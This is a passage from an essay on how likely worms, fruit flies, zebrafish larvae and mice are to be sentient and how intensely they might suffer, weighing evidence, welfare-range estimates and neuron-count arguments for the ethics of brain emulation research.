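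The default is a useful starting assumption for research, but someone comparing research plans needs to estimate how likely it is to be true. Taking it literally would mean setting the chance of consciousness at 100 per cent for the worm, the fly and the mouse. Any reason to emulate worms first would then have to come from how much each animal can suffer. Klein and Barron's theory may be wrong, but it gives a reason to think that a fly is more likely to have experiences than a worm.

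### Evidence from the fruit fly

Flies can remain more sensitive to heat for weeks after an injury. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) amputated the right middle leg of healthy flies, let them recover and put them on a heated surface. Uninjured flies rarely tried to escape at 38°C or below, but each tried about three times a minute at 42°C, which can kill a fly within minutes. Flies that had lost a leg also tried to escape at 38°C. This sensitivity appeared five days after the injury, peaked by day seven and lasted more than three weeks. Most of the behavioural tests compared nine groups of ten flies.

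In people, pain from something normally harmless is called allodynia, and it can follow nerve damage. The researchers found a similar mechanism in the flies. After the injury, signals from nociceptors killed some of the inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord that normally hold back the escape response, and the number of these neurons fell by about 40 per cent. When the researchers prevented the deaths, the injured flies did not become sensitive. When they reduced the nociceptors' ability to receive inhibitory signals, uninjured flies also began escaping at 38°C.

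*Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* adapts the heat test and again reports sensitivity after amputation. The paper comes from another group, so the basic result doesn't rest on a single laboratory.

Shiu's model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so it lacks the neurons whose death caused the sensitivity in this experiment. A model built on the newer maps of the brain and nerve cord could include them. If its developers set inhibition too low, they might accidentally reproduce the state of an injured fly, even though the model's wiring would look normal. Whether a fly in that state feels pain is a separate question.

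Flies also seem to stay alarmed after a threat has passed. In 2015, William Gibson and colleagues repeatedly moved a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies ran faster, hopped and sometimes froze, and the effects grew with the number of shadows. Feeding flies scattered, and they took longer to return to their food after more shadows. The 2023 experiment looked for the same features of emotion in worms, but the evidence of valence is better in flies, because they left their food and stayed away after the shadow had gone. How a fly reacts to a threat also depends on what it is doing. A fly walking slowly when an object looms over it is more likely to freeze than to flee, according to the review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*. The same review reports that flies normally move towards light but may avoid it if researchers clip or glue their wings. Damage to other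 organs doesn't have this effect, which suggests that flies keep track of whether they can fly.

Nearly all this research concerns harm. In 2025, Tilman Triphan and colleagues looked for something closer to enjoyment by giving individual flies a small spinning carousel. Some flies avoided it, but others got on repeatedly and stayed for long periods, with no food or other obvious reward. The researchers call this play-like behaviour and suggest that the spinning may help flies calibrate their sense of their own movement. That explanation doesn't require pleasure or rule it out, since play often has a practical function in mammals that enjoy it. Because individual flies differed, the behaviour is harder to dismiss as a simple attraction to movement.

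*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects, drawing on more than 350 studies. Adult flies and mosquitoes, which belong to the same order, met six of the criteria with high or very high confidence, as did cockroaches and termites. The framework classifies this as strong evidence. Birch and colleagues found that crabs and their relatives met one fewer.

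The score is for a whole order and can combine findings from different species, so fruit flies themselves may not have passed every test. Gibbons and colleagues also found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but this is limited support because there was hardly any research on many combinations of insect and criterion. Barrett notes that there are almost no real data on the eighth criterion, a preference for painkillers when injured.

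### The case against insect pain

The classic case against insect pain comes from a 1984 review by Craig Eisemann and colleagues, which described insects that carried on as usual after severe injuries. An insect kept putting its full weight on a crushed foot, and a locust went on eating while a mantis ate it. Pain usually stops a mammal from using an injured part, so if these insects were in pain, the pain was not serving its most obvious function.

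Parts of the 1984 review are out of date. Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* notes that scientists have since found nociceptors in insects, and that drugs used for pain in mammals also affect fruit flies. But it also reports that insects lack the opioid receptors the review said they had, although they appear to have other chemicals that do a similar job.

The observations about injured insects have held up better. Even Khuong and colleagues' flies moved at a normal speed after losing a leg. But an insect that ignores one injury may still feel another, and resting would do little to help a locust that a mantis is eating. People with severe wounds sometimes feel no pain until they are safe. At most, the observations show that insects feel no pain in some circumstances in which a mammal would.

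A more recent objection is that the relevant changes may happen outside the brain. Khuong and colleagues found a loss of inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord but not in the brain. In people, changes in the spinal cord can make pain worse, but the spinal cord doesn't feel the pain. *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, a 2022 review, says that nobody knows whether the insect brain influences this kind of sensitisation. A 2026 study of fly larvae by Boivin, Zhao and colleagues, *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, suggests that it arises partly in the sensory neurons themselves.

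Defenders of fly pain can point out that, in the amputation experiment, the fly's escape response to stimulation of an intact leg depended on its brain. The heightened signal from the nerve cord therefore reaches a circuit that includes the brain, as it does in a person with nerve damage. This means the fly might feel pain, but the sensitivity by itself is still better evidence of nociception than of suffering.

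Lasting states are also easy to produce without feeling. Gibson and colleagues could describe their flies' alarm as a quantity that rises with each shadow and then slowly falls. A programmer could write the same rule in a few lines, and nobody would think the program was afraid. Such a state is stronger evidence of feeling when it changes many behaviours at once, as fear does in mammals. Experiments have found some of this in flies and less in worms.

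Some sceptics argue that sentience requires something insects lack. In a published reply to Klein and Barron, J. H. van Hateren argued that insects have agency but are probably not sentient because they lack social bonding. Others require a cortex or thoughts about one's own mental states. These views can't all be right, but together they account for much of the doubt about whether flies can suffer, because any one of them, if true, would rule it out.

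### How likely sentience is in each animal

Expert statements increasingly treat insect sentience as a serious possibility, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Biologists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University on 19 April 2024. It states that there is "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*, 2024). The declaration doesn't name nematodes, but because its list is a minimum, it doesn't exclude them. It concerns consciousness in general, not suffering in particular.

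In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch treats insects as sentience candidates but nematodes only as an investigation priority, meaning that the evidence justifies more research.

Published numerical estimates are rare. In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gave two estimates of the probability that fruit flies are conscious, 10 per cent and 25 per cent. A reader's comment on *Short research summary* says that the higher one was closer to Muehlhauser's actual view. He based both on judgement after a long review of the evidence, rather than on a calculation that others could repeat. Both estimates predate most of the experiments described above.

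Estimates of the probability that a worm is sentient depend heavily on how sentience is defined. *The conscious nematode* remarks that on a sufficiently inclusive definition, even a tiny volume of empty space could have more than a 1 per cent chance of sentience. The more inclusive the definition, the less suffering sentience would imply. Two people may therefore give a worm different probabilities because they define sentience differently, even if they agree on the facts about the worm.

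An estimate is easier to inspect if it combines how likely each animal is to be sentient under several theories, weighted by how plausible each theory is. The percentages in this table are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| What sentience requires | Chance that worms qualify | Chance that flies qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Nociception and simple learning | 70% | 90% |
| A unified model of the animal in its surroundings | 5% | 70% |
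| A cortex, higher-order thoughts or something similar | 0% | 5% |

The 70 per cent figure for flies in the middle row allows for Lamey's point that flies might have experiences without feeling pleasure or pain. Suppose a sceptic gives the three theories probabilities of 1, 10 and 89 per cent, from top to bottom. The sceptic's estimate is then about 1 per cent for the worm and 12 per cent for the fly. Someone less sceptical might choose 20, 50 and 30 per cent and get about 17 per cent for the worm and 55 per cent for the fly.

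On this basis, reasonable probabilities range from roughly 1 to 20 per cent for *C. elegans* and from 10 to 60 per cent for an adult fruit fly. Both of Muehlhauser's figures for the fly fall within the range for the fly. Someone certain of one theory of consciousness could justify a number outside these ranges, but no theory has enough support for that certainty.

The ranges are wide because people who agree about what the animals do can still disagree about what sentience requires. Another experiment showing that flies learn, stay alarmed or protect themselves would barely change sceptics' estimates, because sceptics already accept that flies do these things. Evidence about humans could matter more. If researchers established that human experience depends on the midbrain and not the cortex, estimates for flies would rise sharply.

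The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together, because both depend on the same theories. The sceptic thinks a fly is about ten times as likely to be sentient as a worm, and the more sympathetic person thinks about three times. It would be a mistake to combine the highest figure for the worm with the lowest for the fly, which would make the worm more likely to suffer than the fly.

If mice are almost certainly sentient, the earlier example, in which flies were a tenth as likely as mice to be sentient, uses the bottom of the probability range for flies. At the top of the range, the lower probability of sentience makes the expected suffering of a fly run only about 40 per cent less than that of an otherwise identical mouse run. Any larger reduction would have to come from flies suffering less intensely than mice, or from fly emulations being less likely than mouse emulations to share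 any feelings the animal has.

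## Neuron counts and complexity as measures of capacity to suffer

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly. If the intensity of suffering grew in proportion, a fly's worst pain would be 1/500 as intense as a mouse's. This would do much more for ascending order than any doubt about whether flies are sentient. But neurons could affect suffering in several ways, and the case for each is different. More neurons might:

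- make an animal more likely to be sentient;
- make its feelings more intense; or
- give it more feelings at the same time.

The formula for expected suffering uses *p* for the chance of sentience and *w* for intensity. It has no separate term for the number of feelings, so someone who thinks large brains contain more of them would have to multiply *w* by that number.

Most people who use neuron counts treat them as a stand-in for something harder to measure. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, called them a very rough heuristic in a draft of one of his books. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, written for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, Shriver finds surprisingly few explicit arguments for using neuron counts this way, so he constructs several himself.

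### The chance of sentience

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose a "cognitive capacity requirement", under which significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. They note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree. The requirement would prevent such systems from having much moral weight.

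Shriver gives a more concrete reason to expect a minimum number of neurons. Pain seems to require some representation of the body in space, a way to register how bad the damage is, and a connection to behaviour. All of these take neurons, and the worm's 300 may not be enough.

Once an animal has passed the minimum, however, more neurons don't make it more likely to be sentient. A mouse has 70 million more neurons than a fly, but if the fly has everything pain requires, the mouse is no more likely to feel pain. And if sentience depends on particular abilities, researchers can test for them directly, as they do with the eight criteria for sentience. Neuron counts are most useful for animals that nobody has tested, but worms and flies are among the most studied animals in the world.

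The amount of computation an emulation needs is an even poorer guide to its capacity to suffer than its neuron count is. BAAIWorm's detailed neurons take a lot of computation but don't give the virtual worm a more complex mind.

### The intensity of feelings

A brain with more neurons can probably distinguish more degrees of good and bad. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, in an unpublished draft that Shriver discusses, describes two things this could mean. The extra degrees might extend the scale at both ends, so that the worst pain is worse. Or they might only add finer steps between the same two ends, as a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree doesn't measure higher temperatures than one marked in whole degrees. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer the first account, which is the only one that would make *w* larger in a mouse than in a fly.

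Brain scans offer some support for a link between neurons and intensity, because activity in certain regions rises as a person reports more pain. But two people who both rate their pain eight out of ten can have very different scans. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise physical pain from brain scans with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and it relied on reduced activity in some regions as well as increased activity in others. Studies of brain size also conflict. One found that people with thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to painful heat, but chronic pain more often goes with a loss of volume in regions associated with pain. These findings count against a simple rule that more neurons mean more pain. They don't exclude an effect across species, because the differences between people are tiny compared with a factor of 500 between species.

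Shriver also imagines replacing one connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The new network has 62.5 per cent more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before, so it seems implausible that it could suffer 62.5 per cent more.

Neuron counts are a less reliable measure of the capacity to suffer for brain models than for brains. Defenders of neuron counts can fairly argue that animal brains contain few useless neurons, because evolution and development tend to remove them. But redundant neurons stay in software unless a programmer removes them.

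Another argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Bees cast doubt on the first claim because they do sophisticated things with small brains. The second claim conflicts with how people treat one another. Few people would say that a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test.

### The number of feelings

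Bostrom and Shulman distinguish the quantity of experience from its quality. Quantity includes how many subjects have an experience and how long it lasts, while quality includes how strong a pleasure or pain is. A large brain could increase the quantity if it contained several subjects, each with its own feelings. If a mouse's brain contained several subjects, an hour of pain for the mouse would count as several hours, one for each subject.

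Few people think it likely that a single brain contains many subjects, so the argument for taking the idea seriously depends on expected value. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a mouse's brain contains 500 subjects, each about the size of a fly's brain, and it otherwise contains one, the expected number is about six.

Rethink Priorities does not recommend acting on this possibility. Under standard versions of functionalism, very few groups of neurons inside a brain are likely to play the causal role that a conscious state requires. Shriver adds that other improbable ideas with large consequences may support the opposite conclusion, such as the idea that simple minds suffer far more intensely than complex ones.

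In a more radical version, every neuron has a little consciousness of its own. Shriver replies that the same neuron could work equally well in a circuit for pain, pleasure or neither. An extra neuron by itself is therefore no more likely to add suffering than enjoyment.

### Where neurons and complexity disagree

African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans. Most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control the elephant's large body. People born without a cerebellum are conscious, so these neurons probably contribute little to the elephant's capacity to suffer. An alternative is to count only the neurons in regions that produce feelings, but nobody knows for certain which regions those are, and the choice makes a large difference. A mouse's whole brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, but its cortex has about 9 million, only about 64 times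 as many as the fly's whole brain.

Neurons also differ in how much information they process. Shriver argues that the important measure is how much information the relevant parts of a brain can process in a given time. This depends on the number of neurons and connections, the speed of signals and the energy available to the cells. Smaller brains can support more computation in the same volume of tissue because their cells use energy faster. The piece of mouse cortex that MICrONS mapped has roughly as many neurons as one fly's brain, but about ten times as many synapses.

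"Ascending order" is therefore ambiguous, even for the usual sequence of worm, fly, fish and mouse. A rule based on neuron counts puts the zebrafish larva before the adult fly, which has about 40 per cent more neurons. A rule based on behaviour might do the same, because an adult fly walks, flies, courts and fights, while a larva a few days old has a much smaller repertoire. The usual order makes more sense if complexity means having a brain organised like a human's, since the fish is a vertebrate. But resemblance to humans has little to do with complexity, although it is a reason to think an animal is more likely to feel pain as humans do.

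If only neuron counts matter, the choice between fly and fish is unimportant, because the difference between their counts is tiny compared with the increase from either to a mouse. The choice becomes important if fish are much more likely than flies to be sentient.

CyberChild, a simulated infant that the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill designed for research on consciousness, is a harder case. Each region of its brain had only about 21 neurons, but its many regions worked together as the brain of a whole organism. In 2009, another group simulated a generic piece of cortex with 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses. The simulation reproduced some of the brain's electrical rhythms but, unlike CyberChild's brain, it did not control an organism.

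Judged by neuron count, the piece of cortex is vastly more capable of suffering than CyberChild. A functionalist might worry more about CyberChild, because a state in its brain could play some of the role that hunger or distress plays in a real infant. If Bostrom and Shulman are right, however, CyberChild is probably too simple to be conscious to any significant degree. Ranking brain models by the amount of computation can give the opposite order from ranking them by how that computation is organised, and a plan that ranks them by size would overlook models like CyberChild.

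### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate intensity without relying on neuron counts alone. Its researchers compared the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species with that of humans, where a welfare range is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given moment. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains the calculation:

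1. Reviewers searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might be related to the intensity of pleasure and pain. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another. They judged how likely each species was to have each trait.
2. A program converted these judgements into probabilities. A "likely yes", for example, became a probability between 75 and 100 per cent. The program then decided at random whether the animal had the trait, and treated traits marked "unknown" as absent.
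3. Eight models turned the traits into a score, giving five times as much weight to those the researchers were most confident about. Some models simply add up the traits, while others apply a formula, such as cubing the total. The program divided each animal's score by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
4. It adjusted the result for a 28 per cent chance that the speed of an animal's vision affects how much it experiences in a second. It then multiplied by the probability that the animal is sentient.
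5. It repeated this 10,000 times and combined the eight models with a ninth based only on neuron counts, giving all nine equal weight.

The table shows the results for mammals, fish and insects, with humans set at 1. The organisation published the medians and ranges, and the means come from Duffy's account of the same method.

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.484 |
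| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 | 0.175 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0–0.461 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 | 0.136 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0–0.196 | 0.044 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0–0.073 | 0.018 |

These numbers already include the probability of sentience, so they should replace *p* × *w* in the formula for expected suffering. Multiplying them by *p* again would count the same doubt twice. They cover pleasure as well as pain. An animal whose feelings run from –9 to 1 has the same welfare range as one whose feelings run from –5 to 5, but its worst suffering is nearly twice as bad.

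The list doesn't include mice, zebrafish, fruit flies or worms. The closest substitutes are pigs for mice and black soldier flies for fruit flies. A soldier fly's median welfare range is about 1/40 of a pig's, but its mean is about 1/11 of a pig's, and expected suffering depends on the mean. The means are closer together because they take into account the small chance that flies have a large welfare range.

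Even 1/11 may be too low for a fruit fly, since using the fruit fly's probability of sentience instead of the soldier fly's raises the ratio to the pig to about 1/7. Duffy gives fruit flies a mean probability of 45 per cent and soldier flies 29 per cent, although both started from the same estimate. Much of the gap is probably due to the shortage of research on soldier flies, because unknown traits count as absent.

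The fish figures have a similar weakness. The researchers had no initial estimate for carp and salmon, so they used the one for crabs. As a result, carp are rated no more likely to be sentient than fruit flies. If carp were as likely to be sentient as pigs, their mean would be about 0.36, twice the figure in the table. The apparent tie between bees and fish is therefore poor evidence about whether flies or fish should be emulated first.

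### How much the theory matters

The estimates vary enormously between models. A soldier fly's welfare range is about 1/1,300 of a pig's if judged by neuron count alone. For shrimp, the neuron model gives a millionth of the human range, but a model based on measurements of the pain system gives 0.43, according to a comment on the forum post *Yes shrimp matter*. Rethink Priorities left the second model out of its final figures because too much data was missing.

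Adding the neuron model to the other eight lowered the pig's mean from 0.548 to 0.484 and the soldier fly's from 0.050 to 0.044. The fly's mean stayed at about 1/11 of the pig's because the neuron model contributes almost nothing to either average, so including it reduces both by roughly a ninth. Someone who thinks neuron counts are one plausible measure among many will therefore compare flies and pigs much as someone who ignores neuron counts does. Neuron counts substantially change the comparison only for people who are nearly certain they are the right measure.

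Critics object that the ranges are too wide to be useful, since the pig's runs from almost nothing to slightly more than a human's. Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders and puts more trust in broader judgements, which assume that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. It gives a 65 per cent chance that the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of humans, and a 60 per cent chance that the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of the other vertebrates. If the second judgement also holds for fruit flies and mice, a fly's feelings are at least 1/100 as intense as a mouse's. A ratio of 1/500 would then be too low, but a 60 per cent chance is only weak grounds for rejecting it.

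Another objection is that the scores could be too high, because the reviewers found few clear cases of animals lacking a trait. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify reducing its figures by 25 to 50 per cent, but not by 90 per cent. It also concedes that the method is crude because it counts a trait such as parental care as present or absent, even though parental care takes very different forms in chickens and humans.

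A deeper problem is that many of the traits may have nothing to do with intensity. An animal that quickly learns to change its behaviour might be cleverer without feeling more. Rethink Priorities replies that each trait matters on at least one theory of pleasure and pain, and that nobody has an independent way to check the results and discard the irrelevant traits. The lack of an independent check is a good reason not to pick traits by intuition, but it also means nobody can tell whether the total measures intensity.

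Some people reject the results because they seem absurd. Fischer's *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* argues that finding roughly equal welfare ranges for chickens and humans would not by itself refute the project's assumptions. The project's researchers themselves find it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but they couldn't find a principled way to correct this result. The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), edited by Fischer, presents its results as tentative. It also weights its models differently, with 60 per cent on a simple sum of traits, 30 per cent on a model based on neurophysiology and 10 per cent on the assumption that all species are equal. Critics regard such weights as close to arbitrary.

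### Whether simpler minds might suffer more

Some writers think simple animals could suffer more than complex ones. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that an unintelligent animal might need stronger pain to learn what a cleverer animal learns from mild pain. A simple animal also can't tell itself that the pain will soon end. Shriver cites 1970s research on the mental strategies people use to reduce pain, which other animals may be unable to use. One of Rethink Priorities' models, "undiluted experiences", includes a similar idea and accounts for the figures above 1 in some of the published ranges.

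Evolution could make an animal learn more from a signal without making the signal feel worse, by increasing how much the signal changes the animal's nervous system. A programmer can do the same in a learning program by raising the learning rate. Dawkins's suggestion instead assumes that animals learn more from a signal when it hurts more. Many simple animals also avoid common dangers by reflex, so they have less need to learn about them.

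An animal that can't take comfort in expecting its pain to end also can't dread the next attack or despair that the pain has lasted for years. In people, such thoughts are often a large part of what makes chronic pain unbearable. Nobody knows whether thinking makes pain better or worse on balance, and the answer could differ between a brief injury and a long illness.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has proposed another way in which small brains might suffer more. The intensity of pain might depend on the proportion of neurons active during it, rather than the number. A fly in pain might then suffer more than a mouse if the pain activated a larger share of its neurons. But under this proposal, adding neurons for an unrelated task, such as recognising smells, would make pain milder, and a circuit of ten neurons that only signalled pain would suffer as intensely as anything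 could.

Shriver raises the possibility that animals with very few neurons cannot suffer, that among animals in the middle those with larger brains suffer more, and that the cleverest animals can soften their pain. If so, a mouse could suffer more intensely than either a fly or a human. Emulating simpler animals first would still make sense from worm to mouse, but the case for it would be weaker from mouse to human.

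The simpler-minds arguments make it hard to justify certainty that *w* is tiny for flies, though they don't make it likely that a fly suffers more than a mouse. They also show that a lower *p* doesn't guarantee less expected suffering. If flies were a third as likely as mice to be sentient but suffered three times as intensely, a fly run and a mouse run would involve the same expected suffering.

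### From fly to mouse under three rules

The dispute over intensity is about how *w* changes with the number of neurons. The table compares three simple rules, with values scaled so that the mouse is 1.

| Animal | Neurons | Proportional to neurons | Proportional to their logarithm | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 1/230,000 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 1/700 | 0.64 | 1 |
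| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1/500 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The proportional rule fits the view that each neuron adds a fixed amount to the strength or number of feelings. Under the logarithmic rule, every tenfold increase in neurons adds the same amount of intensity. The fly's figure is log 140,000 ÷ log 70,000,000, or 5.15 ÷ 7.85, which is about 0.66. This calculation sets intensity to zero at a single neuron. If feelings began only above the worm's 300 neurons, the fly's figure would fall to 0.50.

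The philosopher Tatjana Višak defends a view that supports the last column. As Shriver describes this view, feelings may represent how good or bad an animal's situation is for its survival and reproduction, compared with the alternatives. A beetle can face the worst possible situation for a beetle, just as a human can for a human. If both brains represent this in similar ways, the two situations should feel equally bad.

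Intensity might instead grow with the neuron count raised to the power of 0.188, which fits the estimates in Rethink Priorities' book fairly well. A fly's intensity would then be 31 per cent of a mouse's. A writer quoted in the discussion of *Yes shrimp matter* believes that consciousness is "super-additive", meaning that neurons produce more of it together than in separate groups. If intensity grew with the square of the neuron count, for example, a fly's would be 1/250,000 of a mouse's.

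Suppose flies have a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, mice are certainly sentient, and fly and mouse runs are alike in every other respect. A million fly runs would then involve as much expected suffering as:

- 600 mouse runs, if intensity is proportional to neurons;
- 197,000 mouse runs, if it is proportional to their logarithm;
- 300,000 mouse runs, if neurons have no effect.

A fly stage of a million runs could plausibly prevent 600 mouse runs, but it is very unlikely to prevent 197,000, because researchers may never need that many. The logarithmic rule and the rule of no effect lead to almost the same conclusion, so the important question is whether intensity is anywhere near proportional to neuron count.

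People who are unsure which rule is right can average them, but the result depends on the unit they choose. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to the proportional rule and 10 per cent to the rule that neuron count has no effect. If the unit is a mouse's suffering, a fly's expected intensity is 0.9 × 1/500 + 0.1 × 1, or about a tenth. If the unit is a fly's suffering, a mouse's expected intensity is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 1, or about 450, so the fly's suffering seems to be about 1/450 as intense as the mouse's.

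Both sums are correct. The first treats the mouse's pain as known and the fly's as uncertain, while the second does the opposite. The first is more reasonable, because people understand pain from their own experience and a mouse's brain is much more like theirs than a fly's is. On that basis, even someone who is 90 per cent sure that intensity is proportional to neurons should treat a fly's suffering as about a tenth as intense as a mouse's, which is fifty times what the proportional rule gives.

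## Larval zebrafish and the dispute over fish pain

The zebrafish larva is the first vertebrate in the sequence from simple to complex animals. Its brain has the same main divisions as mouse and human brains, unlike a fly's. If suffering depends on those divisions, moving from flies to fish is a larger ethical step than their similar brain sizes suggest. But scientists disagree about whether any fish feels pain, and most of their experiments used fish older than the week-old larvae that modellers study.

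### The larva and its brain

Zebrafish are small tropical fish that breed quickly and cost little to keep. European laboratories use more of them than any other animal except mice and rats, according to *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish*. *Quantification of the influence of drugs on zebrafish larvae swimming kinematics* notes that the young are nearly transparent. This lets researchers film nearly the whole brain of a living larva while it responds to something harmful, which nobody can do with a mouse.

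A harmful stimulus first affects nerve endings in the larva's skin. These contain TRP channels, proteins that respond to heat and irritants, and several of them have close counterparts in humans. The signals enter the spinal cord or hindbrain and can travel on to other areas:

- the optic tectum, a layered part of the midbrain that maps the larva's surroundings and helps direct its movements;
- the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and stress;
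- the habenula, which helps animals respond to bad outcomes;
- the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain.

In mammals, part of the pallium develops into the cortex, a sheet of cells with six layers in most places. In fish, the pallium consists of clusters of cells without these layers. Much of the dispute about fish pain is over whether this difference matters.

### The argument from the missing cortex

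The best-known sceptics are Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, and James Rose of the University of Wyoming. Their central argument is short:

1. Feeling pain requires a cortex, or another structure that processes information in the same way.
2. Fish have neither.
3. Therefore fish do not feel pain.

*Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (Key, 2014) gives the anatomical case in detail. *Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016) restates it and drew more than 40 published responses from other scientists and philosophers. *Can fish really feel pain?* (Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2014) concentrates on faults in the experiments. Diggles and colleagues renewed the sceptical case in 2024 and extended it to aquatic invertebrates.

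Key doesn't claim that an animal needs a human cortex. He lists features of the cortex that he thinks any vertebrate must have, in some form, to feel anything:

- separate regions for different kinds of sensory information;
- maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the body or in the visual field;
- layers that receive different inputs;
- columns, which are small groups of cells that connect the layers and process the same stimulus;
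- strong connections within and between regions, which carry signals back as well as forwards.

Some of his evidence for the last of these comes from vision. When researchers use a magnetic pulse to disrupt the signals returning from higher visual areas to the primary visual cortex, people become less aware of what is in front of them.

Key's evidence about pain comes from rats. A rat licks and shakes its paw after an injection of dilute formalin, a chemical irritant. Morphine reduces this behaviour, even when placed directly in certain areas of the cortex. After surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, the rat still licks and shakes its paw, but morphine no longer reduces the behaviour. Key concludes that the drug relieves a feeling that the forebrain produces.

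Rose and colleagues use similar rats to argue that even complex, well-directed responses to harm don't require pain. Rats that have lost everything above the midbrain still struggle against a feeding tube, cry out, and try to bite the syringe during an injection. Rose and colleagues regard these rats as unconscious. But the rats still have a midbrain, and if Merker is right that it can support experience, they may be conscious. The example therefore persuades only people who already think that consciousness requires the forebrain.

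### Birds, patients and the fish forebrain

The standard objection to requiring a cortex for pain is that birds would not qualify. Balcombe (2016), in *Cognitive evidence of fish sentience*, points out that denying pain to birds would go against the scientific consensus. Key had already answered this objection in 2014. He argued that a bird's pallium lacks layers like those in mammals, but that distinct regions act like layers and columns of cells seem to operate across them. In his reply to critics, *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016), he adds that the hearing circuits of songbirds resemble those of mice and monkeys in wiring and function.

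This answer avoids a contradiction but makes the argument less secure. Key notes that anatomists have reassigned parts of the bird forebrain to a different division. Someone applying his test before that revision could have concluded that birds feel nothing. The same mistake could happen with fish, because researchers have studied their forebrains far less than those of mammals.

Elwood (2016) objects in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion* that very different nervous systems can do the same job. Many animals see well, for example, although their eyes and brains have little in common. Key replies that anyone who thinks another part of the fish brain produces pain should say which circuit does it, and how. This is a fair request, but nobody can explain how a human circuit produces pain either. Most of the features on Key's list occur throughout the cortex, including parts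 that have nothing to do with pain. They may be what an animal needs to tell a pinprick from a burn, and an animal that couldn't tell them apart might still find both unpleasant.

The human evidence is also less clear than the argument requires. Antonio and Hanna Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals*, deny that human pain depends exclusively on the cortex. They had earlier studied a patient who could still feel pain after losing both sides of his insula, one of the areas Key considers important for pain. Devor (2016), in *Where is pain in the brain?*, also questions how confident anyone can be that the cortex produces pain. Surgeons who electrically stimulate the cortex of awake patients often cause tingling or flashes of light but rarely cause pain.

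These cases show that people can lose particular areas of cortex and still feel pain, but none shows a person feeling pain without any cortex. The closest are children born with most of the cortex missing, some of whom smile, cry and respond differently to familiar people. Merker takes this as evidence that they are conscious. Rose and colleagues class grimaces and cries in people without a working cortex as unconscious reactions, and the children cannot report whether they feel anything.

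Derbyshire, a sceptic about fish pain, concedes in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* (2016) that circuits below the cortex might support an immediate, raw kind of pain in fish. He thinks the cortex is essential only for pain that an animal explicitly knows it is having. Expected suffering includes any experience that feels bad, so raw pain would count even if the fish could not reflect on it.

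It is also uncertain whether fish lack everything on Key's list. He reports that visual signals spread diffusely through the part of the fish pallium most often compared with the cortex, whereas a mammal's cortex has several connected maps. But he accepts that the midbrain and hindbrain of some fish contain separate sensory regions, layers and column-like groups of cells. He thinks they lack the network of local and long-range connections running in both directions. A complete connectome of the larva could show how far this is true at that age, but not whether such connections are necessary for feeling.

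*Fish welfare in a changing world*, a 2026 review, takes the opposite view of the forebrain. It cites experimental evidence that emotional states in fish involve structures homologous to the mammalian cortex, meaning that both descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. Rose and colleagues argue that shared ancestry doesn't establish shared function. They also reject one of the most direct experiments, in which Dunlop and Laming recorded how the brains of trout and goldfish, as far forward as the forebrain, responded to pinpricks. Their objection is that the researchers inserted the electrodes by hand and didn't check afterwards where the tips were.

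Other experimenters have removed the whole forebrain. Goldfish without one flee an electric shock as quickly as before, and many can still learn to avoid it, though more slowly. Key infers that fleeing is a reflex. Someone who thinks feelings arise in the midbrain would predict the same result, because the operation leaves the midbrain in place. The experiments show that the forebrain helps fish learn from harm, but they can't show whether the fish feel pain.

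Key's argument is a reason to assign a lower probability of sentience to fish than to mice. It does not justify a probability near zero, because it is uncertain whether sentience requires cortex-like circuits.

### Trout, acid and morphine

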